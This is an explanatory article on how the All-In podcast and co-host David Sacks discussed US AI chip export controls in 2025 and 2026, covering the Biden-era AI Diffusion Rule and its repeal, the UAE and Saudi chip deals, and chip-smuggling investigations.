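# The All-In Podcast on Chip Export Controls and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025

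## The podcast, its co-host in the White House, and the AI Diffusion Rule

*All-In* is an American podcast about business, technology and politics, hosted by the venture capitalists Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. From January 2025 Sacks also advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence (AI), so listeners heard a serving official defend policies he had helped make. Several of these policies concerned AI chips, the processors, usually Nvidia's, that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models. During 2025 the Trump administration repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for these chips that the Biden administration had issued a week before leaving office. The Trump administration also agreed to chip and data-center deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and began to promote an "American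 AI stack", a package of US chips, cloud services, models and applications offered abroad.

### The hosts and their audience

The show began in March 2020 and first gained a following among company founders and investors. Palihapitiya runs the investment firm Social Capital, Calacanis is an angel investor, and Friedberg heads The Production Board, a holding company for food, farming and life-science businesses. Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days. He later founded Yammer, a workplace-messaging company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012, and co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. All four make money when technology companies grow, so for them chip policy is a question about markets and competitors as well as security.

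By 2026 the podcast had more than a million subscribers on YouTube. It had also developed close ties to the president. Sacks hosted a fundraiser in June 2024 that brought in about $12 million for Trump's campaign, and Trump later recorded a conversation with the hosts in the Oval Office. In July 2025 the podcast co-hosted a Washington event where Trump gave a major speech on AI.

### Sacks's two posts and the dispute over his investments

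Sacks was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called the "AI and crypto czar" in the press, from January 2025 until March 2026. He also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, a post he kept after leaving the adviser role. As adviser he was a "special government employee", which limited him to 130 days of government work a year. This status required no Senate confirmation and less financial disclosure than a regular appointment, and it let Sacks continue working in business. Critics objected to the arrangement from the start.

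The objection became a public quarrel on November 30, 2025, when The New York Times published an investigation of David Sacks's finances. Five reporters had examined hundreds of his investments, most made through Craft Ventures, according to Fortune (2025). The Newcomer Podcast's *OF COURSE, Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Has ALSO Invested In AI* (2025) charged that Sacks was shaping federal AI policy while having deep financial ties to the companies it affected.

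Sacks replied a week later on his own show, in the All-In Podcast episode *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025), which drew more than half a million views. He denied any conflict of interest and said he had sold significant assets. He argued that government service had cost him money and that the article was meant to scare experienced people away from serving. Many people in the technology industry supported him, and a writer at Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, thought the Times piece had failed to make its own case. Selling some assets does not answer a complaint about the ones he kept, though a list of holdings cannot show that he would have given different advice without them. The repeal and the first Gulf deals had come months before the dispute.

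### How chip licensing works

Export controls are laws that let a government forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them for goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter checks whether the product is on the control list, where it is going and who will receive it. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies, and officials judge the application by a published standard. Under a "presumption of approval" they normally grant the licence, and under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse it. BIS can also write licence exceptions, which allow sales without an application if the parties meet set conditions. It can control chips made in foreign factories that use US technology or equipment, including Nvidia processors made in Taiwan.

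In October 2022 BIS applied this system to advanced AI chips bound for China and Macau. Its officials feared that the Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to develop weapons and monitor citizens on a large scale. Nvidia responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, one limit applied to how fast chips pass data to each other, and Nvidia designed its China models to meet it.

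In October 2023, the bureau dropped the data-passing limit and based the test on two other measures. "Total processing performance" (TPP) measures how much calculation a chip can do each second, and "performance density" divides TPP by the chip's area, as a rough sign of how modern the design is. A data-center chip now needed a regular licence for restricted destinations if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI work at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the higher threshold and almost ten times the lower one. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses the comparison with the lower threshold.

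In August 2023, Reuters reported that Washington was requiring licences for Nvidia and AMD chips bound for some Middle Eastern countries, in a story carried by Inquirer Business as *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD* (2023). The October rule made this requirement general and added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. The law firm ArentFox Schiff lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE among the destinations that now required a licence. The concern was diversion, in which an approved buyer passes chips to a forbidden one, and CSET notes that BIS was especially concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

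BIS could still approve exports that required a licence, and its decision depended largely on who owned the buyer. In CSET's interpretation, BIS would probably approve H100s for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, but probably refuse them to the Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese one. Even in Germany, a subsidiary of China's Tencent would need a licence. A Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips from a cloud provider elsewhere. This practice, known as remote access, does not move any chips across a border.

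### The three tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, turned this patchwork into a single worldwide scheme. The earlier controls had kept even small numbers of chips from a few countries, but the bureau now wanted to control large numbers of chips going to any country, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of them. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then set out who could avoid that requirement and how.

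Eighteen allies and partners formed the top tier: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these countries could buy chips without a licence or a limit, but they had to certify, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent an outsider enough computing power to train a frontier model. The White House (2025) therefore overstated slightly when it announced that no restrictions would apply to chip sales there.

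The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing strict rules for them, with a presumption of denial for license applications.

All other countries fell into the middle tier, which put Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the same class as Yemen. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that friendship with Washington was not enough, and that a country also needed export enforcement that the United States trusted to stop chips from being diverted elsewhere.

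### The country cap, worked out in chips

BIS gave each middle-tier country a total allowance of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 through 2027. Officials would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allowance, and refuse them after that.

To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values:

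1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 chips

CSIS puts the cap at 49,901, which the White House and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) both round to 50,000. Rhodium Group notes that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count against the cap.

CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.25 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older, weaker chips. The cap was plenty for a country with a few universities and a modest cloud industry. But BIS had set it in terms of processing performance, so a country would reach it with fewer chips of each new generation. The cap allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s, or about 13,200 of its GB300s. A country at its limit would keep the same total computing power while the leading AI companies kept adding to theirs.

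### The ways around the cap

The cap was the default, but BIS included several alternatives in the rule, and a large buyer would have had good reason to use one.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Buyers without a licence | 26,900,000 per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Country cap | Buyers with an ordinary licence | 790,000,000 per country, 2025–2027 | About 50,000 |
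| Raised country cap | The same buyers, if their government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 per country | About 100,000 |
| National approval | Approved data-center companies from any country outside the bottom tier | 633,000,000 per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal approval | Approved data-center companies from the United States and the top tier | 7% of the company's AI compute in any one country, 25% in all of them together | No fixed number |

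Small orders did not count against the country's cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to qualify, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations. The size limit for small orders applied to everything a buyer received from all sellers in a calendar year, so nobody could build a large cluster by splitting up the purchase. Companies with a parent in the bottom tier could not use this exemption.

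Approval mattered far more to the owners of big data centers. Under the national version, a company could have built up to 320,000 H100s' worth of capacity in a single country by 2027. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) gives G42, an Emirati AI firm, as a possible applicant. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, and none of their chips would count against the national cap. In return, they had to meet security standards, pass a review by four federal departments and, as CSIS explains, show that they were cutting their dependence on Chinese suppliers.

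Universal approval suited the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One authorization would let them build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. The rule constrained them through percentage limits. Besides meeting those in the table, a US company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States. CSIS lists 19 requirements for this status, ranging from staff vetting to the disposal of old chips.

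### Model weights

The rule covered the weights of AI models as well as chips. A trained model's weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. BIS put weights on the control list for the first time, requiring a licence to export those of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the number used to train GPT-4. By default, it would refuse applications for destinations outside the top tier. Companies from the United States and the top tier could still store their weights in a middle-tier country if they followed set security measures.

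The bureau reasoned that stolen model weights, unlike a stolen chip, can be copied anywhere in the world within moments, and nobody can recall them. It also applied the control to foreign models trained on chips subject to US rules. It warned American cloud companies to be suspicious when the US subsidiary of a firm from outside the top tier wanted to train a model of this size, since the subsidiary might send the weights straight to its parent.

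Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Ordinary use of a model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, needed no new permission.

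### What the authors wanted

BIS said that every export of chips or model weights adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is an ally, and that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It also said that American developers might need to build abroad to keep their lead, and that other countries needed large numbers of chips to benefit from AI. The bureau therefore chose to let the technology spread, but with a delay and security safeguards. It set the allowances for nationally approved companies so that their clusters would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models required.

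The rule also had a commercial purpose. The White House wrote that it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails", a view consistent with Sacks's position on the podcast a few months later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies three aims in the rule: controlling the technology, promoting US products, and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. The leverage is clearest in the raised cap, which a government could obtain only by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's.

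The rule's effect on a country would have depended on the export restrictions it already faced. Gulf buyers had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, and CSIS expected the UAE to welcome a clearer path to obtaining them. Malaysia had faced no such requirement and stood to lose most. It was on course to become the world's third-largest data-center country by 2026, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the biggest tenants.

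BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced its repeal two days before the deadline, so the rule was never tested in practice.

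## The repeal of the rule and the podcast's case against it

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation by burdening companies with new requirements, and it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and, at an unspecified date, a replacement rule.

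### What the announcement changed

Only Kessler's order had an immediate effect. A federal agency normally repeals a regulation by publishing a new one in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and BIS had published nothing there. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the text of the regulations had therefore not changed, but thought the requirements from before the Diffusion Rule probably applied again in practice. Exporters would then need licences for China, the Gulf and the other destinations already on BIS's list, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere.

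On its website, the Commerce Department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF dated a day earlier it wrote that it had "initiated" one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked in November 2025 whether the press release itself counted as a rule. This mattered because agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

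The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, addressed the repeal in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun the rescission and that the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO agreed that the rescission was not final, but decided that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final and was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO issued its decision on May 12, 2026, after companies had spent a year following a policy that differed from the printed regulations.

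### The guidance on Huawei, Chinese models and diversion

BIS issued three guidance documents along with the announcement. They explained how existing law might apply and created no new licence requirement.

One piece of guidance concerned Chinese AI chips. US law forbids buying, selling, using or servicing a controlled item while knowing that someone broke the export rules in making or shipping it. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese chips probably depended on American software or manufacturing equipment that was obtained or used without permission. Anyone using the chips, even outside the United States, might therefore be breaking US law. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three Huawei processors that BIS presumed to be affected, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company could still buy one to take apart and test.

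BIS also warned cloud companies about training AI models for Chinese customers. A supplier might need a licence if it knew the customer's model would serve military intelligence or help develop weapons of mass destruction. This was much narrower than a ban on remote access. A Chinese company could still rent American chips abroad to train a shopping assistant, for example.

The remaining document listed warning signs of diversion, such as a customer that began buying chips only after the October 2022 controls, an undisclosed installation address, or a virtual office. BIS advised sellers to check who owned a new customer and whether its data center could run the chips it had ordered.

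### Sacks's explanation of the rule

On *All-In*, Sacks gave a more political explanation than Commerce had. In the May 2025 episode "Bond crisis looming?", he blamed the rule on about six Biden staffers with no Silicon Valley experience. A week later, in "AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel", he argued that the rule's real purpose was to restrict computing power and that its supporters had only recently begun to present themselves as tough on China.

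He traced this purpose to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its donors fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. Sacks described a close network linking the movement, the Biden administration and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed much of its giving, is married to an Anthropic co-founder who is the sister of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two former Biden officials had also joined Anthropic: Tarun Chhabra, whom Sacks called probably the most powerful Biden staffer on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute.

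Sacks called the network's goal "global compute governance". He said a quick search for the phrase would turn up its main elements: regulation of computing resources (including access to AI chips), safety and security rules, international agreements, and policies on ethical and social questions. He saw the same program in Biden's executive order on AI, the AI Safety Institute, the international AI summits and the Diffusion Rule, which he described as a "global licensing framework to sell GPUs all over the world".

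Sacks thought the policy made no sense as a way of competing with China. He said the United States could either win over the Gulf states or push them toward China, and the Biden administration had been telling them they could not have chips or build data centers. He accepted that AI might one day escape human control, but thought this much less likely than China winning the AI race, which he gave a chance of perhaps 30%. He did not want the United States to lose that race by over-regulating its own companies.

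None of the other hosts disagreed. Calacanis paused the discussion to say that the other side feared job losses and a superintelligence that could kill humanity. He later suggested that companies and politicians were using "useful idiots" to stop others from getting H100s. Palihapitiya said Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, and Friedberg said fear is a good way to gain power. Nobody asked Sacks why the rule exempted eighteen allies, or how many chips the Gulf states could have bought under it.

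### Testing the claims against the rule

Sacks was right about the licensing framework, and the rule had something in common with the compute governance he described, since it limited access to chips and imposed security conditions on data centers. But his complaint about "woke AI" concerned the executive order. The Diffusion Rule did not regulate the political content of models.

Sacks was wrong about the Gulf if he meant the rule itself, which gave every middle-tier country a chip allowance and let approved companies exceed it. He may have meant the earlier licensing system, which had no published allowance.

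The claim about China is the weakest part of his case. BIS had cited the Chinese military in its first AI chip controls, two years before Trump won re-election, and it cited Chinese buyers' use of foreign subsidiaries in the Diffusion Rule itself, so concern about China was not a recent "rebranding". Some officials may also have worried about AI escaping human control, but Sacks did not quote any document in which they gave that as their reason for the rule.

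Anthropic's hiring of Chhabra and Kelly does not supply the missing evidence. An official's next job can suggest sympathy with an employer, but it does not show why the official chose a particular policy. The same is true of Sacks's investments, which his critics have used to make a similar argument. Kelly's institute worked on AI safety, while BIS wrote and administered the export rules.

The complaint about inexperience has more merit, since Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI and an architect of the rule, had come from academia. Still, Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, recalls in Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) that officials spent a year discussing the rule.

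Sacks also said that the country had been on a path toward government-approved dominance by two or three AI companies. The Diffusion Rule would have favored large cloud companies in one respect, because they could best afford the paperwork and security needed for approval. But BIS exempted small chip orders and models that anyone could download. It also put no limit on the chips a company could install in the United States, so a start-up training its models there would not have needed a license.

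McGuire defends wide licensing as a practical response to smuggling. He argues that Chinese buyers get banned chips through other countries, so controls on direct sales to China will fail unless Washington also monitors large shipments to those countries. He also argues that a long American lead would give the government time to write careful rules for powerful models at home, and a person need not be an effective altruist to accept either argument.

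### Objections from companies and allies

Much of the opposition was unrelated to Sacks's theory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the administration dropped the rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Cloud companies faced new paperwork and security requirements in markets where they had previously needed no licence. McGuire concedes that businesses had complained for years that the Biden administration's controls were unpredictable.

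According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule would have capped chip exports to about 120 countries. Many of them had done nothing to offend Washington. The rule also divided the European Union's single market, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one, so a Polish company and a German one could have faced different limits on the same purchase.

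Sacks feared that such countries would turn to China. McGuire thinks they had little alternative to the United States, because it dominates AI and even restricted access to its technology is worth more than membership of a Chinese system. The caps never took effect, so neither view was tested. The May 2025 guidance on Huawei chips suggests that the Trump administration did worry about countries turning to China, though the guidance also made doing so legally riskier.

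### A year without a replacement

BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had described the rule in the government's official agenda as a partial rescission of the Diffusion Rule and a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI securely.

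The text of the Diffusion Rule had also created a problem that nobody seems to have intended. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations and folded it into the worldwide licence requirement (Holland & Knight, 2026). A separate clause for Chinese subsidiaries seemed redundant once every buyer needed a licence.

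Then Kessler told his staff not to enforce the rule. McGuire says some companies eventually took the regulations literally and concluded that a Chinese subsidiary abroad could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips freely, because the separate clause was gone and BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement. Baker McKenzie had read the announcement the opposite way a year earlier.

BIS responded on May 31, 2026 with guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring (2026) describe the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. BIS did not admit a mistake, and a spokesperson told reporters that the requirements had "been in place since 2023" (Quartz, 2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) notes that Trump officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed.

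Tom's Hardware relayed a claim that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. The figure is hard to check because exporters who believe they don't need a licence don't apply for one, so the government gets no record of the sale. The guidance did little about past sales because, according to Hogan Lovells, BIS let data centers continue until further notice to use chips they had received without a valid licence.

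In McGuire's view, it also left Chinese companies another route, which was to have an apparently unconnected firm in Malaysia or Singapore order chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. A separate Biden-era rule required manufacturers to check such orders, but he says the administration was not enforcing that either.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing its end. It dropped the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion. In those five countries, buyers with American parent companies are exempt if they meet the conditions and the exporter reports the sale. BIS also tightened the checks on orders to chip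 manufacturers.

The new rule goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it restricts remote access directly. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with Chinese parents. This is the power of about 760 H100s:

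12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

Data centers already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The limit applies to the combined total of linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between buildings.

In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Sacks had left his adviser post eight months earlier. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The administration was thus licensing large chip shipments to countries such as Malaysia to keep the chips from China, a goal Sacks had refused to believe the Biden officials had. But it did so for only five named countries and set no cap for any of them. BIS is accepting comments on the changes until January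 19, 2027.

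## The chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the same week Commerce announced the repeal. The main buyers in the chip deals that followed were G42, backed by the Abu Dhabi government, and Humain, an AI company Saudi Arabia had just set up. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the biggest project, a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest of its kind outside the United States. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 and several American companies are developing the first gigawatt, a cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI as the tenant and Nvidia supplying GB300 chips.

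Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for the UAE to receive 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Nvidia itself said it would sell Saudi Arabia's Humain 18,000 GB300s at first and several hundred thousand chips over five years.

The Diffusion Rule would have capped the UAE at about 13,200 GB300s for 2025 through 2027. If all the chips in the reported agreement were GB300s, the country would get 114 times as many:

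500,000 × 3 = 1,500,000 chips

1,500,000 ÷ 13,200 ≈ 114

This exaggerates the change, because approved American cloud companies could have built outside the cap. G42's own share is a fairer comparison. G42 would get 300,000 chips over the three years, while Biden's rule would have let a company with national approval install about 84,600 GB300s in one country by 2027. The Trump administration was therefore offering G42 about three and a half times the maximum it could have had under Biden's rule.

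### The trip as the podcast first told it

The hosts first discussed the tour in mid-May, in the episode *Trump’s Big Week*, with the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro as their guest. Shapiro liked the AI deals and thought business ties would draw the Gulf states away from China. But he wanted Trump to make sure the United States had "strings attached" too, and recommended "trust but verify". He was thinking mostly of Qatar's relations with Hamas and the new government in Syria, and nobody in the discussion applied his advice to the chips.

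Palihapitiya had a direct interest in the subject because he helped start Groq, which makes chips for running trained AI models. He told listeners that Groq had just announced a deal worth about $1.7 billion to build data centers in Saudi Arabia, and that it was the only company of its type with an American export licence to do so. He also argued that Trump had secured $2 trillion of Gulf investment in a week, while China had invested about $200 billion in Saudi Arabia and Qatar over fifteen years, though the first figure was promised investment and the second was money already spent.

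### The terms according to Sacks

A week later, in the All-In episode *Bond crisis looming?*, Sacks gave his own account. He had flown to the region separately from the president and called his work there "AI diplomacy". He said the Biden administration's licensing had left the region's data-center plans in a "holding pattern".

Biden's officials did approve some exports, however. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licences from that period.

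Sacks named two main terms of the new framework:

- For each dollar that a Gulf country spends on data centers at home, it must invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States.
- American cloud companies must own and operate at least 80% of the chips in the Gulf data centers.

The 80% term fits the Reuters report that G42 would get a fifth of the UAE's chips. During the segment, Palihapitiya read a news alert that OpenAI was partnering with G42 on a five-gigawatt cluster. Sacks clarified that OpenAI would take one gigawatt as a tenant and that the other four were for other companies. Palihapitiya then read that G42 would match its spending dollar for dollar in the United States, and said this kind of cooperation made a lot of sense.

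Sacks's main argument was that refusing the Gulf states would push them toward Chinese technology. He asked whether Americans wanted these countries to be "the piggy bank for American AI or for Chinese AI". Calacanis, who had visited the region several times, agreed and described its leaders as Western-educated, strategic investors who wanted a say in the companies they funded. He also thought that human rights there were improving and that working with these governments would help more than lecturing them. Palihapitiya reported three calls from "the powers that be" and said the callers were all impressed with Sacks.

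Two details in the segment weaken the argument. Sacks conceded that China could not yet make many chips, so a Gulf buyer turning to Huawei in 2025 might have waited a long time for an order of this size. He also mentioned a plan for a Malaysian data center with Huawei chips. Its backers had walked the plan back within days, and he thought they feared trouble with the US government. If he was right, Washington could discourage a Huawei purchase without offering half a million chips a year. His argument against a permanent refusal was stronger, because a country that can never buy American chips has little reason to avoid Chinese ones.

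### Building at home instead

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, had objected that the United States should build more data centers at home. Sacks replied that it was doing so and that the administration was making power plants easier to build. He added that the matching term would bring in Gulf money for more data centers.

The matching term is a good answer if lack of money is what holds American data centers back, but Palihapitiya and Friedberg both treated electricity as the main limit on American AI. Later in the same episode, Palihapitiya said that anyone ordering a gas turbine for a power plant would have to wait until about 2030. Gulf investment would do little to shorten that wait. The power shortage is a reason to build some data centers where power is already available, which helps the case for Abu Dhabi more than the matching term does. Some of the matching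 money might have come anyway, because the UAE had pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States two months earlier.

### G42's Chinese past

G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 the Republican chairman of the House committee on China asked Commerce to consider export restrictions on the company. G42 said it was removing the Chinese hardware and its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported.

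Sacks did not discuss this history on the podcast. He argued more generally that access to American technology would keep Gulf companies on the American side, and G42's break with its Chinese suppliers is some evidence for that. The break also suggests that placing conditions on access works, since G42 made it while its access to American chips was in doubt.

### Rented chips and stolen weights

A Chinese company could use chips in Abu Dhabi remotely, and an inspector would still find every rack in its place. Sacks did not mention remote access in the May segment. The 80% term helps somewhat, because American cloud companies can check who their customers are and have more to fear from the US government than a foreign operator does. But BIS did not restrict large rentals by Chinese-owned companies until November 2026, so before then an American company could legally have accepted a Chinese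 customer.

Sacks did answer a related worry, that intellectual property would leak from the Gulf to China. He said that China already had at least one of everything in a data center and still could not copy the chips, because making one takes hundreds or thousands of steps that can't be worked out from the finished chip. He is right about chips, but someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without knowing how it was made. OpenAI will need weights in Abu Dhabi if it wants to serve customers from there. It has strong commercial reasons to guard them, but the repeal of the Diffusion Rule freed it from the rule's security standards.

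Outsiders could not tell what had replaced those standards, because the governments had not published the full terms. Listeners had to rely on Sacks's summary, and none of his co-hosts asked to see the text. When Commerce approved chips for G42 and Humain that November, it said the companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it gave too little detail for outsiders to judge those requirements.

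### Sacks on smuggling, in April and in May

Sacks was most dismissive of the fear that chips would reach China from the Gulf, which he told his co-hosts was a "totally fake concern". He said Gulf states earn trillions from oil and gas and have no need to smuggle. He argued that nobody could carry off Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet holding 72 chips, like diamonds in a briefcase, because it is eight feet tall and weighs 3,600 pounds. The United States could send an inspector to count the servers, he said. Calacanis called the worry naive, since these countries wanted the chips for themselves.

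Palihapitiya and Sacks had sounded quite different five weeks earlier, in All-In's *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood*. Palihapitiya said unknown companies were appearing in places such as Singapore or Cambodia and ordering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and that Nvidia checked the paperwork and looked away. Sacks agreed that illegal evasion was real and "a very big problem". He said the Chinese government or Chinese companies were behind the front companies, and that many Western firms ignored the evasion because it was profitable. He wanted more monitoring and inspection, and called BIS one of the few agencies that needed more staff.

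Palihapitiya's main statistic was weaker than his argument. He said 47% of Nvidia's revenue went to China and "Chinese related countries", which appears to be the sum of Nvidia's sales to China, Taiwan and Singapore in its 2025 financial year. Nvidia sorted those sales by billing address. It said that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore, and much of the Taiwanese share came from manufacturers who build servers for American companies.

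Sacks's two positions are compatible if his remarks in May were only about the Gulf. A front company exists to pass chips on and may disappear once it has done so. G42 and Humain are national projects with known addresses, and their governments would lose future supplies if Washington caught them cheating. Those governments therefore have less reason to divert chips than a front company does, but the same may not be true of every employee, contractor or reseller who handles the equipment.

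If a rack's weight made smuggling impossible, it would do so in Singapore as well as in Abu Dhabi, and the front companies from April could not have supplied China either. The NVL72 weighs 50 pounds for each of its 72 chips, which a freight company can easily handle. Nvidia's chips also go into much smaller servers that hold eight.

Counting is the better safeguard. A licence for 35,000 chips would cover about 486 of these racks, few enough for an inspector to count. But inspections require staff, and Sacks had said in April that the responsible agency was short of people, a problem he did not return to in May.

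### The evidence on diversion

The following month, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little anyone knew, but even 10,000 chips is a substantial number.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty. Some of this trade took place in May 2025, the month of Sacks's remark.

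A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They did not charge the company. According to the indictment, a buyer in Southeast Asia took about $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years, and the group sent on at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the conspirators showed auditors non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left. The charges are allegations, but they describe a way to defeat the check that Sacks proposed, because an inspector who only counted servers would have found the right number.

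The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company, shows another difficulty. In a letter to the administration published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators said the company had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site in June, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Seventeen months later the investigation was still open. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws, including American export controls.

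Congress wants to know whether Nvidia interfered with the case. In August 2025 the company contacted the Commerce investigators directly and told them that Kessler had allowed it. Accounts of what happened next differ. The senators cite reports that Commerce passed the case to the Justice Department and that the case changed after Nvidia contacted officials. A letter from two senior Democrats, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), refers to reports that Commerce suspended its investigation. BIS replied that it does all enforcement "strictly by the book".

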